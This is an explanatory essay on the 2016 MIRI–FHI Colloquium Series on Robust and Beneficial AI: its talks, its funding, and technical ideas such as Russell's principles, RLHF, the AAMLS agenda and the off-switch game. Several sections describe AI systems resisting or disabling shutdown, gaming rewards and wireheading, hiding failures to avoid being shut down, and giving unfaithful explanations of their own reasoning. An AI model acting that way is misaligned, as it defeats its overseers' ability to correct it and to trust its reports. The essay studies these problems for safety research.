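# The 2016 Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)

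## How the colloquium came about and how it was run

The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI) was a program of talks and workshops on the safety of artificial intelligence, held in Berkeley, California, from 27 May to 17 June 2016. Its hosts were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at the University of Oxford. Both already worked on the long-term risks of AI, but most of the speakers came from other research groups, chiefly in universities. In *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program*, published online in March 2016, MIRI said the goal was to start "new conversations and collaborations" between AI scientists who cared about safety and had different backgrounds.

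### The problem the organizers had in mind

A capable AI system may competently pursue a goal that differs from what people want. Reinforcement learning (RL) shows most clearly how this can happen, and many of the colloquium's speakers used its vocabulary. In RL, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a rule called the reward function gives a numerical score to what the agent does or brings about. Training adjusts how the agent chooses actions so that its expected total reward goes up. The designer's intentions affect this process only through the reward function, so anything the designer leaves out of it has no influence on what the agent learns.

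*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which can also empty its own container. Suppose it earns one point per gram and the room holds 50 grams. Cleaning the room once earns 50 points, but dumping the dirt and collecting it again earns another 50 every time, so the robot will dump and clean forever. Rewarding the robot for how clean the floor is would close this loophole, but somebody has to notice it first. Russell and colleagues point out that mathematical proof cannot reveal such loopholes, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" against which to check the goal.

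They also explain more generally why a proof of correctness is not enough. Such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong requirement. The colloquium's second week was largely about false assumptions and its third week about wrong requirements.

More capable systems present two more difficulties. A sophisticated reinforcement learning agent may find that it can get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. And an agent with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot finish the task once it is off. An agent is corrigible if it accepts or assists its designers' corrections, including shutdown. Russell and colleagues thought work on corrigibility looked tractable. They also saw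 promise in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches a person act and infers what the person is trying to achieve.

They compared starting the research early to buying home insurance, which is worthwhile even though the house will probably not burn down, so their case did not rest on a forecast that such systems were close. Opinion in the field was mixed. They quoted an earlier panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines. The panel still recommended more research on it. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who co-chaired the panel, spoke at the colloquium.

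### A small field with new money

Few people worked on these questions full time in early 2016. MIRI had ended 2015 with six researchers, twice as many as a year before, according to its *2016 in review* (2017). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew to about 24 people during 2016, but its *Annual Review 2016* includes support staff and outside associates in that number, and the institute also worked on biotechnology, AI strategy and broad questions about humanity's future.

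Much of the new attention from mainstream computer science had come through a third organization, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston. In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter calls for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial as they become more capable: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 signatories on 11 January. The total later passed 8,000. Six people who later spoke at the colloquium are on FLI's list of prominent signatories: Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich, Francesca Rossi, Selman, Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong.

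The priorities paper by Russell and colleagues began as the document attached to this letter. It covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, and sorts the technical work on robustness into four areas:

- verification, or "Did I build the system right?"
- validity, or "Did I build the right system?"
- security, which means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders
- control, or "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

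The entrepreneur Elon Musk soon gave FLI $10 million, and FLI opened a grant competition. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that as of 1 July 2015, 37 teams had won out of nearly 300 applicants, with about $7 million in planned awards. FLI's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the sum as $6.5 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell, supplied $1,186,000 of the total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes AI safety as a "nascent field" and the competition as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on it.

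In its March announcement, MIRI tied the colloquium directly to these events. It promised to take up the kinds of technical questions found in the Future of Life Institute's priorities report and project grants, such as transparency, error tolerance and preference specification. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists eight of the eighteen colloquium speakers as lead investigators of funded projects.

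Russell studied how machines could infer what people want from what they do, while allowing for human limits. For example, that people have not yet cured cancer does not show that they don't care about it. Dietterich had $200,000 to study "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*). Stefano Ermon wanted probabilistic reasoning with guarantees on its accuracy. Rossi studied moral values and safety constraints in decisions that people and machines make together, and Christiano studied how to shape a system's behavior by what a human operator would have done. Selman planned to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to estimate how far and how fast AI could go beyond human level. Bas Steunebrink worked on testing whether a machine keeps to its constraints as it gains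 experience. Michael Wellman studied the risks that trading algorithms pose to financial markets.

A ninth speaker, Alan Fern, presented joint work with Dietterich that MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* connects to Dietterich's grant. MIRI had its own FLI grant, but the grant's lead investigator, Benja Fallenstein, is not on the list of speakers.

The grants had weaknesses that also matter for the colloquium. GiveWell noted that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects, possibly because some strong applicants withdrew. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Almost half the colloquium's speakers came from this pool, so the same doubt applies to the event, and each talk's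 connection to safety has to be judged individually.

### Why the two hosts wanted academic company

MIRI (2016) described its work as foundational research in mathematics and computer science, aimed at making the impact of smarter-than-human AI positive. Its research agenda since 2014, which it called agent foundations, was the mathematics of idealized reasoning and decision-making. On 4 May 2016, three weeks before the colloquium opened, MIRI (2016) announced a second program, on systems that resemble modern machine learning. Half the research team (Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor) would spend most of its time on the new program for at least a year, while work on the older agenda continued. In its newsletter that month, MIRI described the program as a search for ways to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks.

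Those two aims are close to the themes of the colloquium's third and second weeks. MIRI did not mention the new program in its March announcement, so the link is an inference, though an easy one, because three people were about to start work on a subject where most of the expertise was in universities and companies. MIRI also looked for academic partners in other ways. It won a $75,000 grant for a project on corrigibility with Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, but had to cancel because it could not fill the post in time, as MIRI reported in its annual review.

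FHI had closer ties to industry. Its researchers met weekly with colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and the two groups held monthly seminars on technical safety. FHI and MIRI also knew each other well. According to FHI's annual review, ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week-long workshop called "The Control Problem in AI". Its agenda was much broader than the colloquium's. FHI's summer update listed policy and geopolitical strategy, the importance of AI relative to other risks to humanity's survival, and whether countries might develop advanced AI together on the model of the International Space Station, along with value alignment for machine learning and many technical topics. The colloquium's hosts in Berkeley kept to technical questions that looked tractable at the time.

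### Format and program

The colloquium took place in MIRI's new offices in downtown Berkeley. MIRI's event page, *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, describes the weekly schedule. Wednesdays to Fridays had one to three talks a day, each 20 to 55 minutes long with time for questions afterwards, and the rest of the afternoon was free. Weekends were for workshops meant to start new work rather than present finished work. After a few short opening talks, participants listed their own topics and split into small groups, which they could leave or re-form as they liked. Mondays and Tuesdays were open days with whiteboards, breakout rooms and almost nothing scheduled.

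Anyone could apply for all or part of the program, and applicants could propose a talk or a discussion topic. Allowing people to attend only part of it suited busy professors who could spare a day or two, but it also meant that the group changed constantly. Attendance was free, with lunch and dinner provided. MIRI offered some attendees a room at a nearby hotel and refunded travel costs for some.

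Each week had a theme:

- **Transparency** (week 1): how far can people come to understand an AI system's internal states and reasoning without making the system less capable?
- **Robustness and error tolerance** (week 2): when a system fails, for instance because conditions differ from those it was trained on, how can its designers make sure that the failure is mild and easy to notice?
- **Preference specification** (week 3): how can people give a system safe and useful goals, or a safe way of learning them, when it may find unexpected ways to pursue whatever it is given?
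- **Agent models and multi-agent dilemmas** (week 4): how should an agent take account of its own effects on its environment and on other agents, as when spammers change their messages to get past a widely used filter?

The event page lists eighteen talks. One title includes "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, which means a system with roughly human breadth of ability.

| Week | Speaker | Institution | Title |
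|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | AI: The Story So Far |
| 1 | Alan Fern | Oregon State University | Toward Recognizing and Explaining Uncertainty |
| 1 | Francesca Rossi | IBM Research | Moral Preferences |
| 1 | Tom Dietterich | Oregon State University | Issues Concerning AI Transparency |
| 2 | Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees |
| 2 | Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Training an Aligned RL Agent |
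| 2 | Jim Babcock | None listed | The AGI Containment Problem |
| 2 | Bart Selman | Cornell | Non-Human Intelligence |
| 2 | Jessica Taylor | MIRI | Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems |
| 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | UC Berkeley | The Off-Switch: Designing Corrigible, yet Functional, Artificial Agents |
| 3 | Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA (Switzerland) | About Understanding, Meaning, and Values |
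| 3 | Jan Leike | FHI | General Reinforcement Learning |
| 3 | Tom Everitt | Australian National University | Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning |
| 3 | Jaan Altosaar | Princeton and Columbia | f-Proximity Variational Inference |
| 4 | Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets: Implications and Risks |
| 4 | Stefano Albrecht | UT Austin | Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth |
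| 4 | Stuart Armstrong | FHI | Reduced Impact AI and Other Alternatives to Friendliness |
| 4 | Andrew Critch | MIRI | Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents |

Only four of the eighteen speakers belonged to the host organizations. In the March announcement, the organizers had promised researchers from academia and industry, but IBM Research is the only company in the list of speakers, which includes no one from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI.

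### Attendance and conflicting counts

The hosts' own figures disagree in small ways. In its recap of August 2016 MIRI counted 17 talks and four weekend workshops; in the annual review the following March, MIRI counted eighteen talks and three weekend workshops. The workshops are easy to reconcile. Three of them filled weekends, and a fourth, on agent models and multi-agent dilemmas, took up the final day, which was a Friday. (The overview on the event page has that day, 17 June, as a Saturday by mistake.)

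Eighteen is the better count of the talks in the program. The recap may have left out Dietterich's talk, since he spoke at the opening weekend's workshop and there were 17 weekday talks. Or it may have left out Altosaar's, the only one missing from MIRI's later list of 17 talks with public video or slides.

MIRI reported that more than 50 people from 25 institutions took part, with an average of 15 present on any given talk or workshop day. The Future of Humanity Institute's version describes fifteen people as "presenting" each day, which must be a mistake, since no day had more than three scheduled talks. Fifteen people a day over sixteen talk or workshop days comes to about 240 days of attendance, an average of fewer than five per participant.

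## The first two weeks: transparency, robustness and error tolerance

Stuart Russell's opening keynote went well beyond transparency, the first week's theme, because he thought the whole field of AI started from a mistaken assumption.

### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell, in *AI: The Story So Far*, observed that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all take the objective as "exogenously specified", meaning that someone outside the system supplies it. This does little harm while machines are weak, since a person who sees a bad result can change the objective and try again. With a very capable machine, people may not get that chance. Russell cited King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they gave it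 the right purpose. Almost any purpose also gives a machine reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, since both improve its chances of success.

Russell then answered nine objections from people who see no need to worry. Some of his replies are arguments and others are only analogies. He answered "it'll never happen" with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The analogy shows that an eminent expert's denial can be wrong, but not that human-level AI will arrive, since experts have often been right about what would not work.

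Another objection is that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell instead compared AI development to spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. His analogy implies that spending on AI capability far exceeded spending on safety, which was plainly true in 2016.

He replied to the claim that nobody can control research by saying that people do not genetically engineer humans. One case of restraint is enough to refute that claim, but his example has since become weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, although a court later sent him to prison for it.

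Russell made his best argument in reply to the suggestion that designers leave out human goals such as self-preservation. He said that a robot that has to fetch coffee does not need to fear death, but "it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". The task itself gives the robot a reason to avoid shutdown, even if designers leave out self-preservation. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how to build a useful machine that does not choose whatever makes success more likely.

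Russell's own proposal was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He stated it as three principles:

1. The robot's only objective is to realize human values as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the robot is uncertain what those values are.
3. The best source of information about them is human behavior.

The first principle means the robot has no goal of its own that could compete with people's interests. The second gives it a reason to ask questions, explore cautiously and let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out this argument mathematically in the third week. The third means the robot has to infer the objective, and there is a vast amount of evidence for it in what people do and how others react.

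Russell admitted that the evidence is hard to interpret, because people are "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed" and differ from one another. Soon after the colloquium, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described a weakness in the second principle as well. If the robot becomes confident of a wrong answer, the dangerous incentives return at once. A robot that wrongly concluded that people value only the sensation of pleasure might gather resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates.

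Rossi's talk addressed how to represent moral values in a machine. She proposed starting with the formal methods AI researchers already had for describing preferences, because preferences and ethical theories both set priorities over actions. According to the abstract MIRI published, she expected many more issues to arise when preferences and morality mix, both within one person and in a society.

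### Dietterich on explanations

People who cannot see a machine's objective directly might at least ask it to explain its decisions. In *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, Dietterich (2016) began with a reason to doubt the value of explanations, which he called the explanation paradox. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosis. Customers insisted on an "explanation facility" but never used it. Dietterich suggested that people come to trust a system after very little experience with it, perhaps because they assume it works from broad principles when it has memorized thousands of cases. His slides give no data for this. If he was right, the main danger is that people trust systems too much, and explanations that merely reassure them increase that danger.

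He listed seven issues, four of which concern explaining a single system's behavior. One is that some knowledge may have no short description. He cited recent mathematical results with very long proofs, including one on coloring Pythagorean triples (whole numbers that can be the sides of a right triangle), whose computer-generated proof was about 200 terabytes. A neural network may likewise have learned a huge number of local rules that nobody can condense into a paragraph.

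Another is faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches the mechanism that produced the decision. Dietterich proposed testing this by changing a component that the explanation mentions and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. He also proposed letting a user edit the explanation, for instance by deleting a feature that should not matter, and checking whether the classifier changes in the right way. This is hard because the explanation is usually a simplified approximation of the classifier, and a correction to the approximation may not translate back into the original.

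Laboratories have since run tests of this kind on language models, with discouraging results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. It estimated the sum and worked out the last digit along separate paths, but when they asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used it.

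Dietterich's third issue was generality, meaning whether similar inputs always produce similar outputs. An engineer could search for the smallest change to an input that shifts the output by more than some amount Δ. If a tiny change is enough, the system has not learned a smooth general rule, and it may contain a back door.

The fourth was how to measure the quality of an explanation. Dietterich put two question marks after "user satisfaction", which makes sense given the paradox he started with. He preferred to ask whether users act appropriately on the explanation, know when to distrust the system, and can predict what it will do next and when it will ask for help. User studies can measure all of this but are expensive, and he left open whether a cheaper substitute exists.

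### Why guarantees fail on unfamiliar data

The second week was about systems that face conditions they were not trained for. The standard guarantee in machine learning theory is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". If a program learns a rule from enough examples drawn at random from a distribution D, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from D. More training data allow smaller values of δ and ε. The guarantee holds because a rule that often fails on D is unlikely to do well on a large random sample from D. It no longer applies if the new cases come from a different distribution, because the training set is not a sample of them.

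Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues that his own laboratory had run into this problem years before. A program learned to tell types of bugs apart on microscope slides very accurately. But people had prepared the slides for different types on different days, and the size of the air bubbles varied from day to day, so the program had learned to recognize the bubbles. Testing it on more slides from the same days would not have exposed the mistake. On slides of two equally common types, all prepared on one day, bubble size would not indicate the type, and the program would do no better than chance.

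Using a system can also change the data it receives. If an army uses a program to recognize enemy tanks, the enemy has a reason to disguise them. MIRI warned in its description of the week that a system able to plan may have an incentive to conceal failures that would get it shut down. If it did, even good test results could be misleading.

Fern's talk on the opening day had already covered part of this. Fern and Dietterich planned to handle "unknown unknowns", the subject of Dietterich's grant, by adding anomaly detection to a method that outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single guess. Anomaly detection flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. With both techniques, a classifier could behave cautiously when it met a new kind of object. The two researchers also wanted systems to monitor as many variables as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the task, because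 an unexpected side effect may show up there first.

Stefano Ermon was concerned with errors in the calculation itself. The usual fast methods for computing probabilities can be badly wrong without anyone noticing, and Ermon pointed out in *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees* that the difference between 0.01 and 0.96 usually matters. His method adds random constraints that each cut the set of possibilities roughly in half, and it estimates the set's size from the number of constraints needed to empty it. With high probability, the relative error is as small as the user wants, but the method requires solving many hard optimization problems. The guarantee covers only the calculation, not the model behind it, and safety needs both to be sound, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its summary of a grant project on this topic.

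Bart Selman described programs for reasoning and planning, which he called "non-human intelligence". Companies such as Microsoft, Intel and IBM used them heavily to verify software, and he expected advances in them to feed back into AI soon. In the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018), he estimated that the best such programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to combining millions in about 25 years. Jim Babcock discussed how hard it is to test an advanced AI system safely if the system might interfere with the test.

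### Christiano and the objective nobody can write down

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked what it would mean to train an RL agent that does what its designers want. In the excerpt printed in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on robustness and error-tolerance* (2016), he says designers do not really care what reward the agent sees, only that it is "doing the right thing". To make this precise, he imagined an unobserved utility function U that takes a transcript of what the agent has seen and done and scores the consequences of behaving that way. A real kitchen and a good simulation of one can look identical to the agent, so the same transcript may occur in many places, and U averages over all of them.

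Over a transcript τ, the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, …. Ordinary RL maximizes the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + …, while the designers want a high expected value of U(τ). Nobody can observe U or write down a formula for it. The vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt has a rising total reward and a low U. Christiano's formulation clarifies what a solution must do, though it does not provide one. A solution must supply a reward that the agent can see, such that an agent that receives a lot of it also achieves a high U.

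Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried one way of doing this. People may be unable to define good behavior and still be able to say which of two attempts is better. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips and fitted a reward function to their choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total fitted rewards of two clips, the model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

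e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The probability that a person prefers clip A is 50% if the two clips' totals are equal and about 73% if clip A's total is higher by 1. The agent trained on the fitted reward while people kept comparing new clips. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward function.

The method learns what looks good to the people making the comparisons, which can differ from U. In one of the team's experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

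The same method later became a standard part of training language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They had people rank the model's answers, fitted a reward to the rankings and trained the model on that reward with RL. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers still use such learned rewards, along with rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

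This line of research began before the colloquium. Knox and Stone trained agents on human ratings in 2009, and Christiano was writing about agents that act on human approval by November 2015. His talk shows that he had formulated the problem clearly a year before the 2017 paper.

### Taylor's agenda and what became of it

Jessica Taylor presented the research program that MIRI had announced in May and published in July as "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS). MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a written version of a talk she also gave at the colloquium, names three assumptions: that advanced AI will probably resemble more powerful versions of current machine learning, that it may arrive within a couple of decades, and that it is a good idea to build systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer, instead of systems that pursue human values in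 general. She was not confident that all three were true. A participant in the online discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* called the scenario behind the agenda relatively pessimistic, because there would be little time for safety research and AI would rest on poorly understood methods.

The agenda consists of eight problems:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: how can a system notice that its training data do not settle a case, and ask a person?
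2. Robust human imitation: how can a system learn to do a difficult task as a trusted person would do it?
3. Informed oversight: how can a system help people judge its work, for example by listing the books from which its novel borrows?
4. Generalizable environmental goals: how can a system aim to put a sandwich in the room, and not just to make its camera show one?
5. Conservative concepts: how can a system that has to make burritos avoid making tiny ones that technically count?
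6. Impact measures: how can a system build a house without tearing down the neighbors' houses for materials?
7. Mild optimization: how can a system make 1,000 paper clips and stop, without using every available resource to make sure of the number?
8. Averting instrumental incentives: how can designers remove a system's reasons to deceive them, compete for resources or resist shutdown?

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that problems 1 to 3 are about keeping people involved in the system's decisions, while the other five are for cases where nobody can supervise it. Some of the problems overlap. For example, if a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat, the ability to identify ambiguity would lead it to ask whether cats are food, and conservative concepts would lead it to assume that they are not.

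In her talk, Taylor discussed ambiguity identification in detail, using a framework called "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each new input, it outputs either an answer or "I don't know". If its answer is off by more than a fixed margin ε, it loses. If it outputs "I don't know", a person provides the label. The goal is to never lose and to ask for only a limited number of labels.

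In a well-known machine learning parable, a classifier is trained on pictures of Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. Two hypotheses fit the data perfectly: the label depends on the type of tank, or on the brightness of the picture. When the classifier receives a picture of an American tank in sunshine, the hypotheses disagree, so it queries a person for the label. The answer, "American", eliminates the brightness hypothesis. If labels are always correct and there are N initial hypotheses, each query eliminates at least one, so the classifier needs at most N − 1 queries and never makes a mistake.

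However, the true hypothesis has to be in the set, and the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis a computer can hold. Efficient KWIK methods also existed only for sets of hypotheses far simpler than a neural network. Taylor tried a weaker assumption. Let P be the "true" probability distribution over possible rules and Q the one the system starts with. She required only that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. With k = 100, for example, the system must assign at least 0.1% to a rule whose true probability is 10%. Early results were encouraging for some kinds of learning, but they did not lead to a general solution.

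Mild optimization was in a similar state. Taylor had proposed in 2015 that a system choose at random from the best 1% of some set of ordinary actions. If the average action in the set does expected harm c, a random choice from the top 1% does at most 100c in expectation, because at worst that 1% accounts for all the harm. But someone has to find a set of actions that is safe enough for this bound to be reassuring and whose best 1% still accomplishes the task.

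Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and solutions that would hold for systems far more capable than any that existed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a later proposal in research on learned rewards, has the more modest aim of establishing enough trust to say with confidence that new systems are better aligned than current ones. Researchers can test progress towards that aim on existing systems. For several of the AAMLS problems, including environmental goals, nobody had even stated precisely, in mathematical terms, what would count as a solution.

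In August 2016 MIRI predicted modest progress for the year in error tolerance and value specification, the two areas the agenda mostly covers. The following March, it rated the actual progress as "limited" in error tolerance and "weak-to-modest" in value specification, partly because its researchers had spent so much time writing papers. It expected only limited progress in both areas in 2017, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). During that year the researchers working on the agenda moved to other projects, and MIRI cut back its work on it. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still calls the problems highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The agenda's central forecast did hold up, since the most capable AI systems of the following decade were larger versions of the neural networks of 2016.

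## The last two weeks: preference specification and interacting agents

In the third week Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, discussed the last problem on Taylor's list, a system's incentives to resist shutdown. He set out to test a common argument, which he attributed to a fictional skeptic named Sarah, that nobody needs to worry about advanced AI because people can just turn off any system that causes trouble.

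### Why a fixed reward fails

In *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell wanted a robot to be both corrigible and functional, meaning that it does some useful work. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a machine that turns itself off at once is corrigible but useless, as he noted in the abstract printed in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification*.

The robot in his model has three options. It can act and leave its off switch working, act and disable the switch, or shut itself down. Let R_a be its reward if the action goes ahead and R_sd its reward if it ends up off. If it leaves the switch working, a person presses it with probability P. The options are then worth:

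- act, switch working: P·R_sd + (1 − P)·R_a
- act, switch disabled: R_a
- shut down: R_sd

The first value is an average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. If P is 0.2, R_a is 10 and R_sd is 0, leaving the switch alone is worth 8 and disabling it is worth 10. If the designer raises R_sd to 12 to make the robot more willing to stop, leaving the switch alone is worth 10.4, but the robot can get 12 by shutting itself down immediately. The robot is indifferent only when R_a and R_sd are equal.

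People build off switches because they do not know in advance whether they will want to use them, but a designer who fixes the reward has to decide that in advance.

Hadfield-Menell considered three fixes and rejected them all. Penalizing the robot for shutting itself down requires a list of every action that counts as doing so. Designers could make the robot believe that shutdown always comes at exactly the right time, but either that belief is true and nobody needs the switch, or the robot has a false picture of the world. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown, an earlier proposal by researchers at MIRI and FHI, gives it no reason to keep the switch working.

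### The switch as a source of information

His own proposal used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximize the same expected total reward. The reward R(s, a; θ) depends on the state of the world s, the players' actions a, and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and learns more by watching the human. CIRL puts Russell's three principles into mathematical form.

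Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning differs slightly from CIRL, as Hadfield-Menell explained in 2021 on the podcast AXRP. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the reward function it infers will try to drink coffee itself. In CIRL, the robot should have the person's coffee ready while they wash their face. CIRL also accounts for how people may change what they do to teach a robot they know is watching.

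In the off-switch version, let D = R_sd − R_a be the human's preference for shutdown, so that D is positive when she would be better off with the robot turned off. She presses the switch with probability p(D). Compared with acting regardless, leaving the switch working changes the reward by D whenever she presses. The robot's two incentives to leave it working are therefore:

- compared with disabling it: E[D·p(D)]
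- compared with shutting itself down: E[−D·(1 − p(D))]

Here E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The robot is corrigible and functional if both numbers are positive.

Suppose the robot thinks that D is +4 with probability 1/4 and −2 with probability 3/4. A rational human presses the switch only when D is +4. The first incentive is 1/4 × 4 = 1 and the second is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Its best guess is that the action is good, since D averages −0.5, but it gains by letting her stop the action when that guess is wrong.

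If she makes the wrong choice at rate e, the incentives fall to 1 − 2.5e and 1.5 − 2.5e. When e is above 0.4, the first is negative and the robot prefers to disable the switch. If the robot is instead certain that D = −0.5, the first incentive is −0.5 times the chance of a press. The robot then prefers to disable the switch if there is any chance of a press, even though its average estimate of D has not changed.

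Hadfield-Menell's three theorems generalize this example:

1. If the human is rational and the robot is unsure whether D is positive or negative, the robot is corrigible and functional.
2. If the robot is certain of D, it can be corrigible and functional only if the human is rational.
3. If the robot's belief about D is a normal distribution with variance σ², the two incentives are E[D]·E[p] + σ²·E[p′] and −E[D]·E[1 − p] + σ²·E[p′], where p′ is how steeply the chance of a press rises with D.

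In the third theorem, the first term of each formula is the incentive the robot would have if the switch went off at random. The second term is the value of the information the robot gets from a press, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. For a rational human and an average D of −0.5, the incentive not to disable the switch is about 0.20 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.57 when it is 2. The more mistakes people make, the more uncertain the robot has to be to have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

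### The cost of uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues developed the talk into a paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which points out that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch, since the car's task is clear and the child's judgment is poor.

They also asked how uncertain a designer should make the robot. In their simulations, the human did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait for her but made it worse at choosing which action to propose. This loss grew with the number of possible actions, which is a problem for complex systems because they have many.

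### Two objections and some replies

The theorems assume that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers get one sign wrong. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have typed 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it takes that action regardless of what she tells it about θ, even if she presses the off switch. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50. This lowers her expected result by 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain at best.

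If the programmers instead hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, she can get an expected result of 0.9. This works only until the robot finds a way around the switch. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. He thought such a system could probably still be described in the CIRL framework.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made a different objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to three possible goals and starts on the first. It sees people heading for the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong. Shutting down and letting people pursue the right goal is better than pursuing a compromise between the remaining two, if the compromise is bad enough. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is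 right, and then pursue that goal better than they could. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown. The off-switch game leaves this option out, because the robot makes a single decision and can learn only from whether the human presses the switch.

An AI's failure to defer might do little harm if the AI would reliably learn what people value. But if its starting assumptions are wrong, it may become certain of a wrong goal, the danger that Taylor and colleagues pointed out in 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is properly unsure about people's favorite color but still plans to fill the universe with paperclips in that color.

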